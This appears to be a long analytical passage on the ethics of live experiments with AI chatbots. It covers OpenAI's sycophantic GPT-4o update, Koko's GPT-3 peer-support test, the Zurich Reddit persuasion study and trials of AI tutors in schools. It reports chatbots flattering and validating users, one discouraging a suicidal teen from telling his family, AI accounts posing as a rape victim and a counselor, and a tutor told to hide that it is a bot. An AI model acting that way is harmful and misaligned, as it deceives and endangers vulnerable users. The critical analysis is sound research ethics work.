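OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. These covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused on harm a malicious user might do and on answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

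The engineers had made many candidate versions and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to test on live users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The measures OpenAI lists for such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, patterns of use, and side-by-side comparisons, in which a user sees two answers and picks one. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user complained that the comparisons interrupt work and admitted to often skipping them or choosing at random.

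OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then used them again to judge the result. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them, so the A/B test was a poor check on whether the ratings were deserved. This was a worse problem than random choices, which make a test less precise but do not bias it towards flattery.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers had found the model slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The newspaper's sources, however, described a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.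 The accounts could both be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI overruled its testers because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained in public that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got that version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday 29 April. Most people therefore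 had HH for three to five days. Users in the A/B test also had it earlier, but OpenAI did not disclose how long the test ran or how many users it included.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a March release known as GG, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

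OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates. Its *Model Release Notes* for May 2026, for example, describe a change in the response style of a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

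For some releases, the company also planned an "alpha" phase for users who choose to take part. This was the only change that involved asking users for consent, and volunteers who enjoy trying new software may react differently from lonely teenagers. None of the changes gave outside reviewers a say. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

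### Minors and people in distress

OpenAI did not mention minors in either account. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, and about 500 million people were using it each week, so the full release almost certainly reached many teenagers. It is not known whether the A/B test included any. OpenAI was not yet estimating users' ages, so it could have excluded minors only if they gave an age under 18 when they signed up.

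Adam Raine, a California teenager who had signed up for ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. They do not link his death to HH. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died, but the cases do not show how much harm any one version did.

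OpenAI could not have compared the versions on this point either. In early 2025 its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. After GPT-5 came out, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures date from after the most sycophantic versions, so the rates in April may have been higher.

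### How a chatbot test differs from a web-page test

When a company tests a green button on a web page, everyone in the test group sees the same button, and the team can look at it beforehand. A new version of a chatbot only tends to answer in certain ways, and each reply depends on what the person types. The same version responds very differently to a student asking about algebra and a man who thinks he has discovered a formula that will break the internet. Nobody can read these replies in advance because the chatbot generates them during the conversation.

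The treatment also builds up, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. A flattering answer becomes part of the input for the next one, and memory can carry details into later conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used the chatbot for many hours a day, some for weeks or months. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A short A/B test can easily end before such harm appears, and a test of single questions will miss it.

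The usual measures, such as return visits and thumbs-up ratings, may improve even as a vulnerable user gets worse. A person who is losing touch with reality may come back every day and give a thumbs-up to each reply that confirms the delusion. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended counting return visits by saying that people come back to something useful, which is probably right for most users.

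OpenAI had evidence of this problem a month before the update. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported in March 2025 that the company's own research had linked heavy use with loneliness and less socialising. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, both the model's and the user's behaviour can influence social and emotional outcomes. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a good reason not to treat extra use as a sign of benefit. The study also shows that a company can recruit people openly and ask them how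 they are.

### How many users a test needs

Even a company that counted serious harms would need a large test to detect a change in a rare one. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 on the old version suffers a serious harm, such as a hospital stay after weeks of delusional conversation, and that the new version doubles the rate. The number of users needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 + p2) / (p2 − p1)²

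where p1 is the old rate and p2 the new one. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real doubling. With p1 = 0.0001 and p2 = 0.0002, n comes to about 235,000. The company would expect about 24 cases in the old group and 47 in the new one. OpenAI could have run a test of that size, since both groups together would have made up less than 0.1% of its weekly users.

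Finding out whether minors are at risk is much harder. If a tenth of the users are minors, each group contains about 23,500 of them, and the company should expect about 2 cases among minors on the old version and 5 among those on the new one. These are too few to compare the versions reliably, because roughly one time in four the more dangerous version would produce no more cases among minors than the safer one. If the new version doubles the harm for minors but leaves adults unaffected, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, and the company would need about 16 million users per version to detect the change in the total.

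Warning signs are more common than serious harms, so they are easier to study. When a rate doubles, the formula reduces to about 23.5 divided by the old rate. The table shows the results for the invented harm and for the two shares that OpenAI reported after GPT-5, treating each as the old rate.

| What the company counts | Old rate | Users per version to detect a doubling | Users per version to detect it among minors, if a tenth are minors |
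|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm (invented rate) | 0.01% | 235,000 | 2.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 16,000 | 160,000 |

These are lower limits, because the formula assumes that the harm appears before the test ends. If only a tenth of cases appear in time, the company needs ten times as many users. It also has to recognise the cases, which may require people to read the worst conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

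A test large enough to reveal the doubled harm would cause about 24 extra cases. Releasing the new version to 500 million people without a test would cause about 50,000. This difference supports the defence of company experiments that people made after the Facebook study. In April 2025, however, OpenAI was not counting harms of this kind, so even a test on millions of users would not have revealed them.

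### Where Subpart D would place the test

Like the imagined chatbot company, OpenAI could have argued that federal research rules did not cover its test. Suppose it had sent the plan to a review board anyway, with fifteen-year-olds among the users. The plan would have described better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data, and included good evaluation results. The board would probably have found no more than minimal risk under section 46.404, and might have waived assent and parental permission.

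In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A board that knew this, and had also heard the warning from Model Behavior, could reasonably have found more than minimal risk.

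The next category, section 46.405, requires a prospect of direct benefit. A model that is better at science could help a pupil with homework. But the board would have had to compare HH with the version the pupil already had, and the added flattery did not help the pupil learn science. OpenAI had combined the useful and harmful changes in a single model, so a board could not have approved the useful ones alone. The update would also have failed under the remaining categories, for the same reasons as the imagined company's test.

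Subpart D also puts a whole study in a single category, but the risk of this test varied greatly from child to child. It was trivial for a girl who wanted help with an essay but could have been grave for a boy thinking about suicide, and random assignment does not account for that difference. A clinical trial would normally screen such a boy out. To do the same, OpenAI would have had to search his conversations for signs of distress before the test began, which many users would consider an intrusion.

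HH would have looked like a small step when judged against users' daily life, because many of them were already talking to the sycophantic GG. The A/B test had a similar limitation. It compared the new versions with one another and with what users already had, so it could show that one version was worse than another but not that any of them was safe for a child.

### What developers say about tests on minors' accounts

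Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated which accounts belong to people under 18. The system uses signals such as the account's age, the hours when the user is active and the user's stated age, and it defaults to the safer experience when the estimate is uncertain (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI does not say in either announcement whether it includes teenagers' accounts in A/B tests of new models.

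OpenAI now publishes evaluations of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s, in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. The areas it names do not include emotional dependence, although OpenAI's rules for teenage users also bar the chatbot from encouraging it, and it is the harm most closely related to what went wrong in 2025.

OpenAI has been much clearer about advertising. It began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, does not show them to accounts identified as belonging to under-18s. Eligible users see a notice in the product and can avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower usage limits. OpenAI can evidently keep most identified minors out of a live test and tell everyone else about it.

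The closest thing to an opt-out from tests of the model itself is a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that this setting controls whether OpenAI may train on a person's conversations. It is on by default for personal accounts, and it does not let users choose which version of the model answers them. Even with the setting off, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the whole conversation for training. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can decide whether the teenager's conversations may be used to improve the models, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, but they cannot read the conversations.

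Parents have a formal role when a teenager joins. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and its *Europe Terms of Use* ask them to read the terms with a parent. The privacy policy also lists developing new features and conducting research among the company's uses of personal data. This is more than Facebook's policy disclosed in January 2012, but accepting such terms is still not parental permission as Subpart D defines it.

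Google has also tested models in the United States that estimate whether a user is under 18 from search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*. These systems are themselves live tests on minors' accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that deploying its own helps it learn which signals work.

A rule that kept minors out of A/B tests would depend on how well age-prediction systems work, and outsiders cannot yet judge that. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how accurate its predictions were in testing. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or gave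 a false age. The group later rated the teen version an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

State investigators may get some answers. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and asked about sycophancy and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Florida had sued the company earlier that month. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reported that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own statement about the GPT-4o update, so the company's acknowledgement of the failure is now being used against it.

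A separate version for teenagers makes it easier to exclude them from tests meant for adults, and it would let OpenAI count harms among minors separately. But it makes adults a poor substitute for teenagers in tests of changes to the teen version. OpenAI must then either try a change on some teenagers first or release it to all of them after offline checks alone.

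## Koko and the University of Zurich: AI experiments on people who were not told

OpenAI's users at least knew that they were talking to a machine. In two other experiments, people received messages that AI had helped write, in places where they expected to hear from other people. Koko, an online peer-support service, sent such messages to people who had come for emotional help, and it did not ask a review board first. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used them on people debating on Reddit, even though an ethics committee had warned the researchers that the plan was problematic.

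### Koko's test of GPT-3

On Koko, people describe a problem anonymously and other users reply. The service promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you", according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). In October 2022, Koko began letting the users who write replies ask for a draft from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They could edit the draft, send it or reject it. Over a few days, the test produced about 30,000 AI-assisted messages, and about 4,000 people received replies from it.

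Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the test on Twitter in January 2023. He reported that recipients had rated messages written with AI help significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and that replies had arrived about twice as fast. But he wrote that the messages stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from its users and then revealed it. Morris replied that they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explained that "people" meant himself and his team, who had begun to find the messages sterile.

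The helpers knew about the AI, since they chose whether to use it. Recipients saw the notice "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". It gave no further details, and the only way to opt out was to leave the reply unread, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), an NBC News report. Morris said that users had also learned about the idea when they joined. Koko therefore told people something, but the notice mentioned neither GPT-3 nor a test. Koko's users were already used to a bot that guided them through the service, so a recipient could easily have thought that the bot had only passed the message on.

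The results are hard to interpret. Morris told NBC News he had no official data to share. Helpers decided when to use GPT-3, so the higher ratings may partly reflect which posts they used it for. A rating also shows only that someone liked a message. Koko did not report whether recipients felt better or worse the next day, which matters more for a person with depression.

Morris maintained that the test needed no informed consent. CanHealth's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) reports him saying that everyone consents to use the service, that Koko collects no names, email addresses or other identifying details, and that a university study of this kind would count as "exempt". He also told Vice that Koko did not plan to publish the study. Whether or not these arguments were sound, the Common Rule probably did not apply to Koko, which, according to Morris, had received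 no federal funding.

But they are weak as a description of what the Common Rule would have required. The closest exemption, for benign behavioral interventions, applies only to adults who agree in advance. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko's website said that most of the more than 2 million people who had used its services were adolescents. Anonymity doesn't make the test exempt either, because Koko was changing the messages people received rather than only studying old records. Morris was also judging his own project, which federal advice warns against.

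Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what Koko had done to keep people in acute crisis out of the test. Morris answered that Koko always directs users at higher risk to crisis lines and had closely monitored the replies. A human also had to send each message. These were real safeguards, and more than Facebook had in 2012, but nobody independent had checked whether they were enough. After the criticism, Morris said Koko was looking for a way to have an outside board review changes to its product.

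### Koko's studies of people at risk of suicide

Koko also ran studies with universities. A review board did review these, but decided that they were not research on human subjects. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) evaluated three self-help courses of five to eight minutes each that Koko offered on the social network Tumblr. When a user searched for a term such as "depression", or slang for suicide such as "sewer-slide", Tumblr displayed crisis lines and Koko's chatbot sent the user a message. Software then sorted users by what they wrote about their troubles, and directed those who disclosed self-harm to crisis lines and to a course called Project SAVE.

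Users completed the courses 6,179 times in about a year. In the two courses that measured it, hopelessness fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations of the before-and-after differences, and people who took Project SAVE reported less self-hatred afterwards. There was no control group, and these results cover only people who finished. Between 25% and 57% of those who started a course finished it, and anyone who felt worse and left would not appear in the results.

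Minors could take part in this study. For Project SAVE, which asked users their age, Dobias and colleagues analysed only data from those aged 13 to 19. Stony Brook University's review board was consulted, and the study counted as "nonhuman subjects research" because the data came from an anonymous programme evaluation. The paper mentions Koko's privacy policy and terms of service but describes no parental permission.

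In August and September 2022, Koko randomly assigned people in crisis to different kinds of help. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Cognitive Therapy*, describes the study of 374 people aged 18 to 25 who had used crisis-related words on platforms such as Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram. Koko's chatbot asked them what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested danger, it asked whether the trouble was suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an eating disorder, abuse or something else, and then assigned them to a group.

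The control group got a crisis hotline number. The other group got a one-minute exercise that asked them to name triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to. It ended with a safety plan to save as a screenshot and information on reaching a hotline. The exercise was a fixed questionnaire, so AI had a much smaller role than in the GPT-3 test. Ten minutes later, people who had done the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness than the control group. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had received.

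The consent screen consisted of Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which explained that Koko could use people's data for research. Nobody signed a separate consent form. Morris argued that asking for more at that moment would have driven many people away and cut them off from help. That is a serious objection to a long form, but Koko could have given everyone the hotline number first and then asked in two sentences whether they would join a study. People who declined would still have received what platforms normally provide.

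Stony Brook's board again found that there was no research on human subjects. Jessica Schleider, a Stony Brook psychologist and co-author, explained that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, while her team had only analysed records without names. Cornell's board had reasoned in much the same way about Facebook. The finding may be correct about Stony Brook's part in the study, but no board reviewed Koko's intervention in the lives of 374 people at risk. Koko's funding placed it outside the rules, and Stony Brook's role was too limited for them to apply.

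A board might well have approved the trial. Both groups received at least the usual hotline information, the exercise was short, and Cohen and colleagues were right that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines they are shown. A board could still have asked for a clearer explanation and a follow-up longer than ten minutes, and asked how Koko kept minors out. An age range in the results does not show that minors were kept out, because researchers can apply an age limit during analysis, after younger people have taken part, as Dobias and colleagues had done.

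### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The Zurich team did go to an ethics committee. Its experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum does not allow bots or undisclosed AI-generated text. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team set up 34 accounts, but that shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users, stopped 21 of them within two weeks. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 AI comments.

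The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the text for harmful content. The reply usually appeared about 15 minutes after the post. The table gives the share of comments that earned a delta.

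| Who wrote the comment | What the AI had to work with | Share earning a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | The post and guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% (13–25%) |
| Generic AI | Only the post | 16.8% (12–23%) |
| Community-style AI | The post, after training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% (5–14%) |
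| Human users | – | 2.7% (2–3%) |

The team summed this up as three to six times the human rate. The gap is too wide to be luck, but it does not show that the AI argued six times as well. The analysis left out more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because those posts had since been deleted. Many of the human comments were also hasty, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The most intrusive part of the design was personalization, in which a model guessed a person's private characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. The personalized version did about as well as the generic one, and any difference was within the margin of error.

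The AI also posed as people who did not exist, such as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a trauma counselor. The software developer Simon Willison quoted instructions that the team had planned to give the models. The instructions prohibited lying about facts but allowed the models to "make up a persona" and describe that person's past. This is a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because if a supposed rape victim changes someone's mind about sexual violence, the experiment cannot show whether the argument or the false experience persuaded that person.

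### The ethics committee's advice

The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the request for review in April 2024, as part of a project with four studies. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and wanted the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team told nobody on the forum beforehand and broke its rule on AI, yet stated in its draft that the committee had approved the study.

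The university said that the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body, but a study of political debate would normally fall outside that requirement. An American review board can stop a study that the Common Rule covers. The Zurich committee also may not have seen the whole plan. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, reported that the researchers later added personalization without seeking approval for the change.

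The researchers argued that they could not ask for consent because people who know about a persuasion experiment behave differently. Research ethics allows some deception for reasons like this. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the lack of consent. Researchers must also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

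Hurst thought the counselor persona probably failed the first of these conditions, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She admitted she might not have foreseen this problem if she had sat on the committee. The American waiver of consent has the same condition. The exemption for benign interventions permits deception only if adults agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them.

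Other methods existed, although each is somewhat less realistic. Researchers can recruit people for a study of online discussion and disclose its exact purpose only at the end, as two Irish misinformation researchers describe in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. OpenAI had tested its models on existing posts from r/changemyview and asked paid evaluators to judge the replies, so nobody was deceived. That method can compare the quality of arguments, but it cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The Zurich experiment did not measure lasting changes of opinion either.

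After the experiment, the researchers informed the moderators, who told the forum in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The university first replied that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal. But it also formally warned the principal investigator, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported. It promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before an experiment. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

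The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner could not tell whether the university, its faculty or individuals had conducted the research, which she needed to know before deciding whom to investigate. An ethics committee can do little to enforce its advice on a plan if the university does not regard the resulting study as its own.

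### Could they have screened people out?

Reddit accepts users from the age of 13, and the Zurich team could have tried to exclude minors with the model it was already using to guess the ages of about a third of the posters. Running it on everyone and skipping those who seemed to be under 18 would have been simple, although it would have missed some teenagers and meant profiling more people. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes only one filter, which removed posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The same step could have removed posts about rape, abuse or suicide, with almost no effect on a study of persuasion in general. That would have kept AI accounts posing as survivors away from the people they were most likely to hurt, although it would not have caught a distressed person writing about teachers' pay.

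Koko faced a harder choice because its service was for people in distress. It could have limited the GPT-3 test to adults by asking users their age, as Project SAVE did, and to less serious problems by using the software that already detected signs of crisis. Excluding people at risk would have defeated the purpose of the crisis study, so a study of that kind needs clear consent and close monitoring instead.

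### The Therabot trial: consent and monitoring

A trial at Dartmouth College shows that researchers can test a chatbot openly on people with mental health problems. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They had built the chatbot, Therabot, to give therapy through conversation. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and all participants gave informed consent. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Therabot for four weeks or go on a waiting list, and measured their symptoms after four weeks and again after eight.

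The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Therabot was designed to direct users to emergency help if it detected a crisis. Staff read the conversations after the messages had gone out and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer, such as medical advice.

After four weeks, scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. These effects are large, but a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing, while those with a chatbot get attention and may expect to improve. The trial cannot show that Therabot works as well as a therapist,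 or that it is safe for the people it excluded, who resemble those in Koko's crisis study.

The monitoring would also be difficult to keep up outside a trial. Staff stepped in about once for every four of the 106 people in the Therabot group. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000 interventions in four weeks. Removing the staff after a successful trial would mean releasing a product that the trial had not tested.

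No comparable trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot with adolescents appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, Allan, Khazem and colleagues randomly assigned 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single-session interventions, including one delivered by chat. Their abstract does not describe the chat as AI, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots like Therabot, but it shows that researchers can run randomized studies with teenagers at risk.

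Under Subpart D, a Therabot trial for teenagers would probably fall into the category for research that may benefit the child directly, so one parent's permission could be enough. Even requiring one parent's permission could keep out some of the teenagers who most need help, since Dobias and colleagues note that teenagers often fear a caregiver's involvement. The researchers would also have to tell teenagers beforehand when staff would break confidentiality. When testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* simulated crises in Sonar and Alongside, two products that schools already use, a real person called the test account's guardian and notified the school.

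## AI tutors tested on school pupils

Schools are the easiest place to test a chatbot on teenagers because pupils already attend regularly and take tests, and a headteacher or district can agree to a study of hundreds of them. Researchers have also published the designs and results of the main trials of AI tutors, whereas companies rarely publish those of A/B tests on teenagers' accounts.

### A tutor that helped with practice and hurt exam scores

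*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. PNAS, which had also published the Facebook experiment, published the final version of the paper in 2025. The pupils, in grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session a teacher went over a familiar topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without any help.

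The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. Some classes had their books and notes. Others had a plain chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and resembled ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor, whose instructions included the solution to each problem and common pupil mistakes, and required it to give hints but never the full answer. The table shows average scores out of 1.

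| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain GPT-4 tutor | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| Guarded GPT-4 tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No significant difference |

Pupils mostly used the plain tutor to get answers, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put that question to the tutor ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the exam, which suggests that pupils copied answers without taking them in. Pupils who had used the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the harm, just as users' ratings did not reveal ChatGPT's flattery.

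Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave everyone a reason to try but also made grades depend partly on the group each pupil was randomly assigned to. The plain tutor raised practice scores by more than it lowered exam scores, so if the two counted equally, its users gained marks while learning less. Pupils who had only their books got lower marks overall than both of the other groups. A review board could have asked the school to leave the practice marks out of final grades.

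An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail, including the laptops, the timetable and the grading, but that description does not mention consent or ethical review. PNAS requires ethical review, so a board presumably saw the plan. A teacher and a staff member watched each class to keep pupils off other websites, which protected the experiment more than the pupils. The description includes no rule for stopping early, though one might not have helped. Even after four sessions, the fall in exam scores was only about two and a half times its standard error, a measure of random noise, so the results of one session would probably have been too noisy to trigger such a rule.

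### Who agreed to the later trials

Google's LearnLM team, which adapts AI models for teaching, ran a more cautious trial with Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British schools use. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 took part at five schools. When pupils in the control group got a question wrong, they saw a pre-written hint. Pupils in the tutoring group got a chat instead, which was randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, which drafted the messages. A qualified teacher had to approve, edit or replace every draft before the pupil saw it (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*).

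The teachers accepted about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they reviewed their changes afterwards, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. After help from LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The results apply only to a supervised tutor. The teachers often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and without supervision it might have driven those pupils away.

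The pupils gave informed consent, and the researchers told them that their tutors might rely on AI. The paper does not mention parental permission, which Subpart D would normally require unless the study was exempt. Google DeepMind's research ethics committee reviewed the plan. The paper calls this review independent, but the model being tested was also Google DeepMind's.

The researchers were less open during the chats. They instructed LearnLM, "Do not let students know you are a bot", and one of its sample replies reminded rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true because a teacher approved each message, but it would be false if Eedi kept the same instructions after removing the teachers.

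Google obtained broader consent for a trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes. Half the classes used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Parents consented, pupils assented, and the education ministry authorised the trial. The trial's public registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), records that a national ethics committee approved the trial four weeks before the lessons began. Field staff were to visit the schools daily.

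Maths scores in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations higher, with a wide 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49, and pupils who started out stronger gained more. With three weeks left, Google replaced the model behind Gemini. The researchers allowed this because they wanted to test what an ordinary class would get. That is a fair aim, but the parents, the pupils and the committee had all agreed to the study before Google released the new model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown that a newer model can behave worse, so a committee could reasonably ask to be told about such a change.

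Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, treat changes to AI products as normal and argue for quick trials that schools can repeat as those changes happen. Their trial of Medly, an AI science tutor, lasted four weeks in English secondary schools. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one. Pupils given Medly scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who revised on their own.

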